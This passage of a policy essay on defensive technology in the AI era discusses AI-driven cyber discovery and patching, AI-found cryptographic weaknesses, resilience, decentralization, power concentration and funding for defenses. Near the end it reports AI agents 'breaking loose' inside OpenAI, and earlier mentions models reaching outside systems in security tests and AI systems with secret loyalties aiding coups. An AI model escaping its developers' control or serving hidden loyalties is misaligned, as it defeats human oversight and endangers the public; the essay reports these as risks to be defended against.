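Restricting access to such models gives defenders only a limited head start. The AI Security Institute found that two models whose weights anyone can download were four to seven months behind the leading ones in cyber ability, down from six to ten months in its 2025 tests. The institute cautions that downloadable models may not match the more recent jumps as quickly. If they do match them as quickly, an organization with early access has roughly half a year to find and fix flaws in its software and get the fixes to its users.

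### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

A fix protects nobody until people install it. Someone must discover the flaw, the software's maintainers must write and test a repair, and then every organization that uses the software must update its own machines. Publishing the fix also alerts attackers to the flaw, so a user who delays the update may be in more danger after the fix comes out than before.

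A simple calculation shows why faster discovery can make this worse. On average,

known but unrepaired flaws = fixes published per day × days taken to install each one

Suppose an organization's software receives one fix a day and its staff take 30 days to install each one. At any moment, 30 publicly known flaws are unpatched. If AI raises that to ten fixes a day and the staff still take 30 days to install each one, 300 flaws are unpatched. To get back to 30, the staff would have to install each fix within three days.

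The flow of software fixes has increased. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that large companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in a month, according to Alexander Martin's *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). The Linux figure probably overstates the danger, since that project counts almost any bug that might affect security. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organizations to connect fewer systems to the internet and to install fixes within hours, KBY Technologies reports in *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. A company that runs its website on rented servers may manage that, but a hospital can't restart its scanners whenever an update arrives, and the makers of some factory equipment no longer exist to issue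 fixes.

AI helps less with this stage than with discovery. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports an argument by Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Chismon starts from a security researcher's maxim that all of an attacker's problems are technical. Defenders also have to get permission, avoid interrupting the business and answer for mistakes. An attacker whose AI agent crashes a server tries another, but a company whose agent crashes the same server while updating it may stop using the agent. The AI Security Institute used AI models to look for faulty settings in its own cloud systems and fixed some that it found, but methods that took more human work gave clearer and more useful results.

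In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform cyber operations within months. In late September, Martin reported record numbers of fixes but no comparable rise in attacks, and officials had still not seen one in early November. The NCSC, the UK's cyber agency, then announced that it had observed "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI, as Martin reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). Some of these attackers may have previously used other tools, so the announcement does not show how much the total number of attacks has grown.

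The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses in these attacks were new. Attackers were using AI to exploit familiar ones faster, more persistently and at lower cost. So far, AI seems to have helped defenders most with finding unknown flaws and attackers most with exploiting old ones.

In the raiding model, a lower cost per attempt can make raiding profitable even if the chance of success stays the same. Suppose an attempt costs 50 dollars, as in the quickest Zero Energy run, and a successful one brings in 10,000 dollars. The attacker breaks even at a success rate of 0.5 percent, so a defense that stops 99 percent of attacks would still leave an average profit of 50 dollars per attempt. Real criminals have other costs, such as laundering the money and the risk of arrest, so the actual break-even rate is higher. But as attempts get cheaper, defenses that stop most attacks become less of a deterrent.

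*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* includes, among other propositions about cyber conflict, the view that successful defense does not discourage attackers. If true, this would undercut the idea that better security selects against them. The view is plausible while attackers lose almost nothing from a failed attempt, but that could change if police and banks made crime less worthwhile in other ways. Ransomware gangs are at least a suitable target for selection because, unlike a cult that wants destruction, they live on what they take and would have to find other work if attacks stopped making money.

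### When the mathematics is only a conjecture

Encryption also rests on mathematics, and AI has exposed weaknesses in some of it. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses have always existed because they are in the underlying mathematics. The companies did not name the affected methods or publish how they found the weaknesses, and they see no immediate threat to the public.

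The US government had already issued two notices on 2 December that differed in tone. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), found no immediate and widespread threat. In its own notice, the NSA described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Both notices could be right if only a few very capable attackers could use the weaknesses soon, but neither the agencies nor the companies have published enough for outsiders to tell.

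Formal verification of a program does not protect against a weakness in the cipher it uses. A cipher is secure if some mathematical problem is too hard for an attacker to solve, and nobody has proved that the problems in common use are hard. Cryptographers trust them because many skilled people have tried to solve them and failed. Programmers have verified some encryption code, including code in popular web browsers, but their proofs show only that the program computes the cipher's formula correctly.

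Encryption therefore favors defenders only as long as attackers have no shortcut, and AI models are good at looking for shortcuts. The joint statement makes an exception for the post-quantum standards of the US standards agency NIST, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. They rest on different mathematics and do not share these weaknesses. But their security is also a conjecture, and researchers have spent fewer years trying to break them. A cautious designer can combine an old and a new method so that an attacker has to break both.

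Replacing the affected cryptography means installing new encryption on a very large scale. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems to the new standards several years from now, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. If two of the most capable technology companies need months, a small bank or a water utility will probably need longer. New encryption also does not protect messages that an attacker copied earlier and kept, whereas a repaired program is safe from the old flaw as soon as it is running.

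The episode also went well in some respects. As far as anyone has disclosed, people who wanted to fix the weaknesses found them first, and a safer replacement was ready because NIST had prepared it for another threat. That is what differential technology development is supposed to achieve. But two companies found weaknesses independently within months, so others can probably find them too, and secrecy will not protect anyone for long. The joint statement similarly cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries. The Rupture Brief observes that, for now, knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming private to two companies and the officials they consult. Buterin wanted protection that does not depend on trusting such a group.

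### Whether software can be finished

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws, defenders who search hard enough eventually leave attackers nothing to use. The curl result looks like an early sign of this, because years of auditing had left little for a powerful new model to find. But it might mean only that Mythos Preview and the earlier tools were good at finding the same kinds of flaw. Defenders who rely on searching can remove only the flaws that current methods can find, and a better model next year may reveal more. A proof avoids this difficulty, because the list program will never read past the end of a list of known length, however capable the attacker's next model is.

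Software also keeps changing. Suppose programmers add 20 new flaws to a system each month, and defenders then repair half of all the flaws present. The number left at the end of each month settles at 20, because 20 old flaws and 20 new ones make 40 and the defenders remove half. If AI lets them repair 80 percent, the number settles at 5. If AI also helps programmers write twice as much code with the same care, they add 40 flaws a month, and the number settles at 10. Searching for flaws never brings the number to zero while programmers keep adding new ones, but proving the code before release can eliminate the flaws that the specification rules out.

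Even if software were perfect, attackers would have other ways in. In the summer of 2026, models from several companies reached real outside systems during security tests, and Martin reports that most of them used basic methods, such as exposed login details. A verified program will admit an intruder who has a valid password, because its specification requires it to. Attackers can also deceive employees, whose behavior nobody can formally specify.

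An endpoint is therefore realistic for parts of a system. The best candidates, such as kernels, compilers and the code that reads incoming messages, are small, change slowly and have a purpose that people can state exactly. AI should make it practical to verify many more of them. A whole company, with its staff, suppliers and constantly changing applications, has no such endpoint.

Verified components can still protect the rest of a system if designers put them in the right places. Suppose a gang gets into a hospital's email through a careless click. If a verified kernel keeps the email program away from patient records, and a small verified program prevents anyone from overwriting the backups, the gang has little to hold for ransom. Cheap AI agents can repeat an attack thousands of times, so they will eventually get through a barrier that fails once in a hundred tries, but not through a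 verified barrier whose specification is correct and whose hardware is sound.

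## Resilient infrastructure and decentralized security

Air filters, verified software and better locks are meant to make attacks fail. Resilience and decentralization matter when an attack succeeds anyway. Resilience means a successful attack does less damage, because people have backup power, food or communications. Decentralization means nobody can control the whole system by seizing one part of it. Supporters of d/acc usually want both, but a system can have one without the other.

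Ukraine's wartime internet became resilient without becoming decentralized. About an hour before Russia invaded in February 2022, hackers began disabling tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network that the Ukrainian military used. Terminals for Starlink, the satellite network of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, arrived within days and took over much of that network's role. But Musk controlled Starlink, and when Ukraine asked him that September to switch on coverage near Crimea for a drone attack on the Russian fleet, he refused and Ukraine could not overrule him.

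### Reducing the damage

The harm to expect from an attack depends on how long people take to recover as well as on whether the attack works:

expected harm = chance of success × (immediate damage + loss per day × days until recovery)

Security lowers the chance of success. Resilience lowers what is inside the parentheses.

On 23 December 2015, hackers who had broken into the networks of three Ukrainian electricity companies opened the circuit breakers at about 30 substations and cut off power to some 225,000 customers. They also damaged the control systems to slow the repair. Crews still restored power within about six hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. A more automated grid with fewer crews might have taken much longer to restore.

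Puerto Rico had a far slower recovery after Hurricane Maria in September 2017. Nishant Kishore and colleagues surveyed 3,299 households there and found that they went an average of 84 days without electricity before the end of the year. They estimated 4,645 more deaths than usual, though with a very wide interval of 793 to 8,498. Households attributed about a third of the deaths after the storm to delayed or interrupted medical care. An attacker who brought down the same power lines could have caused many of the same deaths.

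Solar panels with a battery can keep an oxygen machine running through such an outage. The battery is usually necessary because most rooftop systems without one shut off when the grid fails, to avoid electrocuting repair crews. Food reserves help people get through longer disruptions. Switzerland, for example, requires importers to store enough of most staple foods to last three to four months.

In the raiding model, resilience lowers v, the value of a successful attack, but only for some attackers. A government that bombs power stations to force concessions gains little if the blackout hardly hurts. With weak defenses (p = 0.6 and c = 4), halving v from 10 to 5 turns an average gain of 2 into a loss of 1, the same change that strong defense achieved by lowering p. A thief, however, doesn't care how quickly the victim recovers. Reserves may even attract thieves, because a full granary will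 feed an army that captures it.

### Leaving nothing to seize

In 1532 Francisco Pizarro, with fewer than 200 men, captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa and used the emperor's authority to give orders to an empire of millions. The Mapuche of southern Chile had no emperor to capture, and Spain fought them for decades, lost its towns south of the Biobío River, and in 1641 accepted the river as a frontier. Disease and civil war had weakened the Incas, so their dependence on a single center of command was only part of the reason they fell. The Mapuche also kept raiding Spanish settlements, so people who are hard to conquer are not necessarily peaceful.

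Splitting a key among several organizations protects it only to the extent that they fail for different reasons. Suppose an attacker has a 20 percent chance of corrupting any one organization, and so a 20 percent chance of getting a key that one organization holds alone. Now suppose nine organizations each hold a part, and any five parts are enough to use the key. If the attacker's chances are independent, the probability of corrupting at least five is about 2 percent. But if all nine run the same flawed software, one intrusion may work on all of them and bring the risk back to 20 percent.

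Bitcoin, a digital currency that runs on a blockchain, kept working in 2021 after its network lost roughly half of its computing power. Computers called miners compete to add each new block of transactions to Bitcoin's ledger, and miners with more computing power win more often. Researchers at Cambridge estimated that China had about 44 percent of this power in May 2021, when its government began shutting miners down. In late June a new block took about 14 minutes on average instead of the intended 10, until the network automatically made the competition easier. Computing power was back at its earlier level by about the end of the year.

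But the protection has a limit, which Buterin (2015) described in *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* long before he proposed d/acc. A system like Bitcoin's is provably secure if attackers hold less than 25 percent of the mining power and everyone else acts rationally and without colluding. An attacker large enough to succeed pays nothing for the attack. China's share of the mining power was well above 25 percent when its government drove the miners out, and many moved their machines abroad. If the government had seized the machines and run them instead, nobody could have relied on that proof.

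### Correcting false claims without a censor

Information defense needs decentralization more than most kinds, because anyone with the power to remove falsehoods can also remove inconvenient truths. Volunteers write and rate the corrections in Community Notes on Twitter (now X). A simple majority vote would let the larger political camp win every time, so the system estimates why each person rated a note as they did:

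predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's own score + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The program infers raters' viewpoints from their past ratings, without using political labels. If everyone in one camp approves of a note and everyone in the other rejects it, viewpoint explains the ratings and the note's own score stays near zero. If most people in both camps approve, viewpoint explains little and the score rises. The site shows a note to all users once its score passes a threshold.

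Notes that appear are mostly accurate. Matthew Allen and colleagues checked 205 notes about Covid vaccines and judged 97.5 percent of them entirely correct. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues compared posts that received notes with similar posts that didn't, and found that a note cut later reposts by 46 percent but reposts over a post's whole life by only 12 percent. These figures imply that about three quarters of the reposts had already happened when the note appeared (0.12 ÷ 0.46 ≈ 0.26). Yuwei Chuai and colleagues found no clear fall in engagement with misleading posts when the site extended notes to more users, and suspect the notes came too late.

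Notes may also prompt authors to delete their posts. Yang Gao and colleagues found that authors were 32 percent more likely to delete a post if its note became public. This matters for selection because a falsehood that embarrasses its author attracts fewer imitators than one that only spreads less. But most proposed notes never reach the threshold for publication, so most people who post falsehoods aren't embarrassed in this way.

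Many people rate Community Notes, but X still owns the system. X publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders can rerun the calculation and detect tampering, but they can't stop X from changing the rules or switching the notes off.

### When the protector is the aggressor

Who owns a defense matters most when the owner can also use force. Suppose one army becomes strong enough to stop every raider. For ordinary raiders, p falls almost to zero, and they give up or disappear. But the army's own p is close to 1, and it would lose almost nothing by attacking people who can no longer resist. In the raiding model, it would gain almost the full 10 from every raid, compared with 2 for an ordinary raider facing weak defenses. Aggressive agents would be rare, but the one that remained would have more to gain from aggression than any of the others ever had. Selection could not correct this, because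 no rival would be left to replace the army.

In the past, would-be tyrants needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could refuse, but advanced AI could do their work instead. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, name three dangers: AI workers who are loyal only to an institution's leaders, AI systems with secret loyalties, and a small group with exclusive access to the most useful abilities. One of their remedies is to empower several actors who can check one another. Buterin has a related worry about large organizations, which used to become clumsy as they grew. According to cryptonewz's *Vitalik Calls for Decentralized Future to Prevent Societal Collapse*, he argues that automation now makes coordination easier and that proprietary technology keeps rivals from copying the leader.

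nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23 percent. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend. It comes largely from gut feeling, so the reasons behind it deserve more attention than the number. Most of the risk involves a head of government. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8 percent, mainly because a government can notice a company growing too powerful and stop it. If nonplus is right, putting governments in charge of all defense would strengthen the actors most likely to seize power.

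### Whether careful companies should stay in the race

People who think advanced AI is dangerous disagree about whether anyone can be trusted to build it first. In autumn 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander published *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the view that AI companies worried about catastrophe should stop even if their rivals do not, and that their worried employees should quit and tell the public why.

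Alexander's first choice is a pause that binds everyone, including governments. His second is a pause among the companies that take alignment seriously. Alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Alexander doubts that the global pause will happen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, reports that Alexander therefore expects a large share of the good outcomes to come from a fallback called Plan C. In Buterin's summary of Plan C, the careful companies build a lead and pause together just before AI becomes truly dangerous. They then work on making one system safe and release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up.

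The best argument for Plan C is that caution takes money and time, which only a company with a lead can spare. *Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026) argues that if the leading companies paused now, the others would catch up and everyone would adopt riskier strategies. (The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says the views are independent.) This is an argument from selection, because if everyone who worries about AI leaves the industry, the people who remain will worry less, just as Bostrom's hobbyists lose ground to single-minded rivals. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which Alexander adds that war is evil but nobody should ask Ukraine to surrender unilaterally.

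Mowshowitz accepts that a global pause is unlikely, but doubts that moderate forms of SURA would hurt Plan C overall. After the recent cryptographic findings, he also warned in *AI #197* (Zvi, 2026) that AI will keep gaining abilities nobody planned for, and that some could be terrifying if closed American models were not far ahead.

In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin answers Alexander with a distinction from one of Alexander's earlier essays. An asymmetric weapon, such as logical debate, works better for people who are right, while a symmetric weapon, such as violence, works equally well for anyone. Buterin considers Plan C symmetric because every company that trusts itself has the same reason to race. If several companies followed the plan, each might see the others' speed or weaker safeguards as a threat, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few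 Hands* (2026). The contest would then select for companies that are good at racing, and their belief in their own good intentions would not slow them down. Buterin says he has only medium confidence in all this.

Buterin also objects that Plan C gives most of the world no enforceable claim on the benefits. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports his concern that wealth-sharing schemes could mainly help citizens of the company's home country.

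Pace thinks Alexander's analogy with Ukraine misses what the careful companies are doing. He imagines drug cartels arming to overthrow the government of Mexico, and a group of citizens arming to overthrow it first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterward. He asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should then reward the citizens' militia. Ukraine is defending what it already has, while the militia wants to take something that belongs to everyone, so the choice between the analogies depends on which of these building superintelligence first more closely resembles.

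Some of the disagreement is about an extreme version of SURA. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that a company stop its most advanced training and move staff to alignment and products, then resume if nobody else pauses. The company would lose some of its lead but remain a competitor, which weakens the objection that only reckless developers would be left.

### Copying a model or splitting it

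Buterin would give defensive tools to as many people as possible. He is also sympathetic to companies that release open-weight models, which let anyone download the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He suggests a "transparent sandbox" in which several jurisdictions each physically hold part of a powerful model's weights, so that no single organization has the complete set.

Publishing a model's weights and splitting them among several holders are both forms of decentralization, but they have opposite effects on the number of people who can misuse the model. Anyone who downloads published weights can act alone, whereas if nine jurisdictions each hold a part, none of them can use the model without the others. Publishing makes sense for abilities that help defenders more when everyone has them. Splitting makes more sense for an ability that one person could use to cause a catastrophe,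 although the holders could still collude against everyone else.

*Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (Naam, 2026) argues for publishing model weights because people who run websites and power plants need strong AI to secure their own systems, and a central authority can't do that for all of them. Competition among several companies with closed models already reduces the danger of monopoly, and Naam thinks open-weight models reduce it further. He also proposes using different companies' AI systems to check one another. Naam was born in Egypt under a dictatorship, and he considers concentrated power a greater danger than widespread AI.

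### Keeping dangerous abilities scarce

To keep catastrophic abilities away from attackers, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments track advanced AI chips, much as they track uranium, and protect the weights of the most capable models from theft. Companies would add safeguards against misuse, as DNA suppliers do when they screen orders for dangerous sequences. The best argument for these controls is that publishing a model's weights is irreversible. If a model turns out to help people make weapons, a company can withdraw access if it runs the model itself, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have copied.

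Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the only state with superintelligence could overwhelm its rivals, as the conquistadors did the Aztecs, and might build an unshakable tyranny. They expect rivals to prevent this by threatening to sabotage any project that seeks dominance, with methods from hacking to missile strikes on data centers. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Power would remain divided among a few states, but only because each could attack the others' AI projects. Better defenses could undermine this standoff, since a state with secure software and well-protected data centers could pursue dominance without fear of sabotage.

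Bostrom makes a more general case for central control in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and a few sheets of glass, and somebody among billions of people would do it. He argues that continued invention may produce a technology that is similarly destructive and easy to use. Civilization would then probably be devastated unless it had left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition, in which states can't reliably prevent crimes, the world can't solve its hardest coordination problems, and people have very diverse motives.

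Suppose one person in 100 million would use such a weapon. In a world of 8 billion, that is 80 people. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of getting past the defenses, the chance that all 80 fail is only 45 percent (0.99⁸⁰). Defenses that cut each attempt's chance of success to 0.1 percent would raise that to 92 percent. So would policing that stops 72 of the 80 before they act. Buterin's approach reduces the chance that an attempt succeeds and Bostrom's reduces the number of attempts, so better defenses reduce the need for policing. Bostrom argues, however, that for some weapons the chance of success may stay high however much people spend on defense.

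The wearable tag that Buterin attacks as an example of central control comes from Bostrom's paper. Bostrom estimates that tagging everyone would cost less than 1 percent of world output. He doesn't recommend doing so today and acknowledges that a despot could abuse it, but he thinks a civilization facing a cheap enough weapon might have no better choice.

Concentrated power backed by offensive weapons might even end harmful competition. Suppose two governments jointly monopolize the most advanced AI and prevent everyone else from building it. Some of their leaders want to put every resource into growth, while others want everyone to live well. If both groups could retaliate with devastating force, the ruthless leaders could not remove the generous ones, just as the United States can't impose its will on North Korea. Good lives for all of humanity might take only a tiny part of what advanced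 AI could produce, so a few generous leaders would be enough to provide them. Assadi's states are safe for the same reason, but in his example every state has an antimatter bomb.

The arrangement works only if generous people are among the few who hold the weapons, and everyone else has to depend on their goodwill. The more holders there are, the greater the risk that one of them attacks by mistake or stops caring about retaliation. The arrangement would also stop selection just after a contest that rewarded the willingness to disarm everyone else, so it might preserve the traits that d/acc's supporters want to see disappear.

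### The facts in dispute

The two sides disagree most about whether there is a cheap, catastrophic attack that widespread defenses can't stop. Naam says he would reconsider if he believed an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. Those who want restrictions think somebody will eventually find such an attack, through AI or biology. Since biology currently favors attackers, the case for withholding help with pathogens is much stronger than the case for withholding tools that repair software.

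They also disagree about what a lead can accomplish. If downloadable models stay only months behind the leading ones, as they are in cyber ability, restrictions can give defenders time to prepare but can't keep an ability scarce for long. A short lead weakens the case for Plan C because it leaves little time for safety work, but it also makes the monopoly Buterin fears less likely. A lead that grew quickly would make both the plan and the monopoly more realistic. Chip controls or AI that speeds up its own development could lengthen the lead.

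Nobody knows whether a company or government with a decisive lead would use it as promised. Buterin doubts that promises about safety would survive intense competition. Irving observes that companies tend not to act on ambiguous evidence about how others will respond, yet Plan C requires several of them to recognize the critical moment and stop together. Supporters of open models also have to assume that defenders will use what they receive. There is some reason to doubt this, because people are slow to install software fixes.

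## Whether funding can make defenses arrive first

Protective technologies can arrive before the attacks they are meant to stop only if somebody funds them early. The people who would benefit often have little reason to pay, while the companies building more capable AI have a lot of money and are moving fast.

### Why markets undersupply defense

In an MIT economics lecture, Gruber (2024) defines a public good as one that many people can use without using it up, and that its supplier cannot keep from people who don't pay. He explains that the right amount of a public good depends on its total value to everyone. Private buyers consider only their own benefit, so they buy too little.

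Suppose 10,000 companies use the same free program, and a thorough security audit of it would cost $200,000 and save each company $100. The total savings would be $1 million, five times the cost, but no company will spend $200,000 to save $100. A company that paid anyway would be $200,000 behind competitors that got the same protection for free. Competition therefore selects against companies that pay for shared defenses, much as it selects against Bostrom's hobbyists.

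This problem affects some defenses more than others. A respirator mainly protects its wearer, who can buy one. A landlord can charge tenants for clean air, although fewer infections in the building also protect people outside it. Published instructions for a vaccine, or a repair to free software, help people all over the world who pay nothing. Buterin's preference for open technology makes the problem worse, and he admits that avoiding central points of control "inherently frustrates many traditional business models".

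Buterin wrote in a 2023 essay that maximizing profit will not lead to the right technologies. Michael Nielsen replied in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023) that Buterin does not explain how to change the market so that it produces them. Nielsen, a scientist, likes much of Buterin's program but thinks it relies largely on an appeal to values, and that safety remains undersupplied despite such appeals. He points out that the makers of the Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. Higher prices would have kept the vaccines from some people who needed them, so the extra profit would have to come from governments or donors.

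### Ways to pay for what everyone shares

In *The political economy of d/acc*, a short talk at Devcon, Eli Dourado (2024) argues that economic history is full of privately supplied public goods, and that people who want to reduce AI risks without central control could use the same methods.

London's fire brigades illustrate both the method and its limits. After the Great Fire of 1666, insurance companies ran their own brigades because putting out fires reduced their claims. Ten insurers combined their brigades in 1833, and the joint force also fought fires in uninsured buildings, since those fires could spread. But a huge warehouse fire in 1861 cost the insurers so much that they asked the government to take over, and a public brigade replaced theirs in 1866. Cyber insurers have a similar interest in the security of software that many of their customers use.

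Conditional pledges are another method. Each of the 10,000 companies could promise $25 toward the audit, to be paid only if at least 8,000 sign. A company that signs doesn't risk paying for an audit that never happens, and it can't count on the others to reach the threshold without it. This is harder to arrange for a worldwide good, because the parties may never find one another and it's hard to tell a free rider from someone who doesn't want the good.

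Buterin has worked on a method called quadratic funding, in which a sponsor adds money to small donations according to a formula:

total for a project = (√first donation + √second donation + …)²

A project receives $10,000 if a hundred people give $1 each, but only $100 if one person gives $100. Sponsors with a limited budget scale these amounts down. The formula treats many small donations as evidence that many people benefit. Buterin acknowledges the common criticism that funding then follows popularity, so visible applications get money and the obscure components they depend on get none.

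Quadratic funding also has no way to mark a project as harmful. Buterin noticed that a fully neutral version would fund both sides of a war. He proposed letting donors pay to reduce a project's funding, and many people hated the idea. This gap is serious for d/acc because funding whatever many people like does not favor defense over attack.

His newer design, deep funding, is meant to find the obscure components. Jurors compare two projects at a time and judge which contributed more to a third, because people are bad at judging value in isolation. In a study he cites, people offered roughly $80 to save birds whether there were 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 of them. Competing AI models fill in the comparisons jurors had no time for, and the models that best match the jurors' answers get the most weight. Deep funding could help donors spend money well, but they still have to provide it.

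### The money so far

Much of Buterin's giving came from a huge number of tokens that the creators of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, sent him unasked. In 2021 he gave many of them to a Covid charity in India, which returned $100 million in 2022. He used that money for Balvi, his fund for pandemic research. His largest AI-related gift was to the Future of Life Institute, which valued the tokens it received at about $665 million. The institute is a nonprofit better known for campaigning to limit and slow AI than for building defenses against it.

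A defense budget held in cryptocurrency can lose half its value within a year. In January 2026 Buterin set aside 16,384 ether, the currency of Ethereum, for open and secure software and hardware, when it was worth about $45 million. At the price of $1,333.75 that EconoTimes gave on 5 December, the same amount would be worth about $22 million, though he may have sold some of it earlier at a higher price.

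Entrepreneur First invests in companies instead of making grants. According to 80,000 Hours, its defensive program gave founders 12 weeks of living expenses, then 12 weeks of help preparing to raise money. In exchange, Entrepreneur First got an option to invest $250,000 in each company. This model suits products that customers will buy, such as respirators or security tools, better than it suits a published vaccine design.

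Governments and AI companies have larger programs. The UK government launched a £100 million AI Biosecurity Lab with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in October 2026, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google DeepMind Join UK’s New AI Biosecurity Mission* (Ishtiaque, 2026). DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a contest from 2023 to 2025 for AI systems that find and repair software flaws.

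| Program | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Balvi | 2022 | $100 million |
| DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge | 2023–2025 | about $30 million in prizes |
| Buterin's ether | January 2026 | $22–45 million |
| ARPA-H's BREATHE | under way in 2026 | $150 million |
| Project Glasswing | April 2026 | up to $100 million in credits |
| UK AI Biosecurity Lab | October 2026 | £100 million (about $130 million) |

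The programs in the table total a little over half a billion dollars over several years. In 2025, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent about that much every half day on buildings and equipment, much of it on data centers for AI. Their combined spending for the year was roughly $400 billion.

The comparison exaggerates the imbalance because the table is far from complete. For example, it omits long-standing government programs. These can also shrink. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 messenger RNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, about as much as the table's total. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI, pledged $25 billion in October 2025 for health and "AI resilience", but did not announce how it would divide the money or when it would spend it. Organizations also spend more than $200 billion a year on cybersecurity,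 mostly to protect themselves, as the theory of public goods would predict.

A funder also cannot use the ratio to work out how much defense is enough, because some data centers run models that repair software and some defenses are cheap. Five years of air filters for every care home in England would cost less than those companies spend in five hours. The shortage is easiest to see in inexpensive work that nobody is responsible for, such as the ultraviolet lamp trials that no manufacturer had a good reason to pay for.

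### Using a head start

Leading AI developers can also give defenders time, because for a while after a new ability appears, only those developers have it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why this period exists and why it ends. Training a model to a given level gets cheaper every year, because chips improve and better methods need fewer calculations. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy, for example, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

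Falling costs have two effects. The access effect is that more people can afford an ability that only the largest companies could afford before. The performance effect is that the same budget buys a better model, so the largest companies move on to new abilities while others are still acquiring the old ones. Dangerous abilities should therefore appear first at the companies that spend the most, and then spread.

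A rough calculation gives the length of the head start:

delay in years = log₂(leader's budget ÷ follower's budget) ÷ doublings in efficiency per year

Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the computation needed for image recognition halved every nine months and that AI chips' performance per dollar doubled every two years. Together, these rates imply that effective computation per dollar doubled about 1.8 times a year.

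| Follower's budget | Delay |
|---|---|
| One tenth of the leader's | 1.8 years |
| One hundredth | 3.6 years |
| One thousandth | 5.4 years |

The last delay is close to Buterin's rule of thumb that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what takes a supercomputer today. But the rates come from older image programs, and the calculation assumes that every follower trains its own model rather than downloading one. Downloadable models have been only four to seven months behind the leading ones in cyber ability.

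Publishing a model's weights immediately ends the head start for that model, and theft of the weights can do the same. The head start also shrinks when an ability reaches a ceiling, because the leader stops improving while followers catch up. Even then, a company with more chips can run many more copies of its model for defense. A leader that slows down for safety also loses some of its lead, unless its rivals slow down.

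Defenders can also lose time because nobody tells them to prepare. A developer may not discover what its model can do until after release. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) recount in the LessWrong post *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, and that the company gave only a partial account at the end of July. For two months, outsiders could not prepare because they did not know about the problem. By the same account, Anthropic came across its model's hacking ability by March and announced Project Glasswing in April.

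Other uses of a head start are less advanced or less specific. In July 2026 Google was giving governments and researchers wider access to some of its AI tools because of concern about biological risks, according to International Business Times' *Google DeepMind Is Preparing For AI's Biggest Risk* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that defense will be a primary focus when the company deploys its models. Pachocki added that the need for defenses must not become "an excuse for recklessness". The warning is necessary because any company can justify going faster by promising to use its lead for protection.

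Pilz and colleagues doubt that companies will always develop such defenses unprompted, and suggest that governments may have to hire them to do it. Some defenses, such as a system that repairs sensitive networks without waiting for a person, would also need legal permission. In biology, a better model may not be enough, because even a very good model might not find a cure for a biological agent that somebody designed with a weaker one.

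### If AI comes too soon

The objection Buterin found most compelling was that strong AI might arrive before his defenses. As he put it in January 2025, artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) might be three years away, and superintelligence another three. In November 2026, he wrote that AI had gone in two years from chatbots to proving the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and that some people thought a superintelligence able to destroy the world might be less than three years away.

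Money speeds up some kinds of work much more than others. Suppose a new way of cleaning air needs two years of trials, one year for regulators to write a standard and seven years to install in most buildings, for a total of ten years. If extra money makes installation twice as fast, the total falls to six and a half years. Even if installation becomes ten times as fast, the total is still 3.7 years, because the trials and the standard take three years. A trial of respiratory infections has to wait for winter regardless of its funding.

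Funders can save more time by paying for several steps to happen at the same time. In 2020 the US government paid companies to manufacture Covid vaccines before trials had shown whether they worked. If the trials had failed, the government would have thrown the doses away, but the trials succeeded and people got the vaccines months earlier. A funder could likewise install air-cleaning equipment while trials continue and accept that some of it may prove useless.

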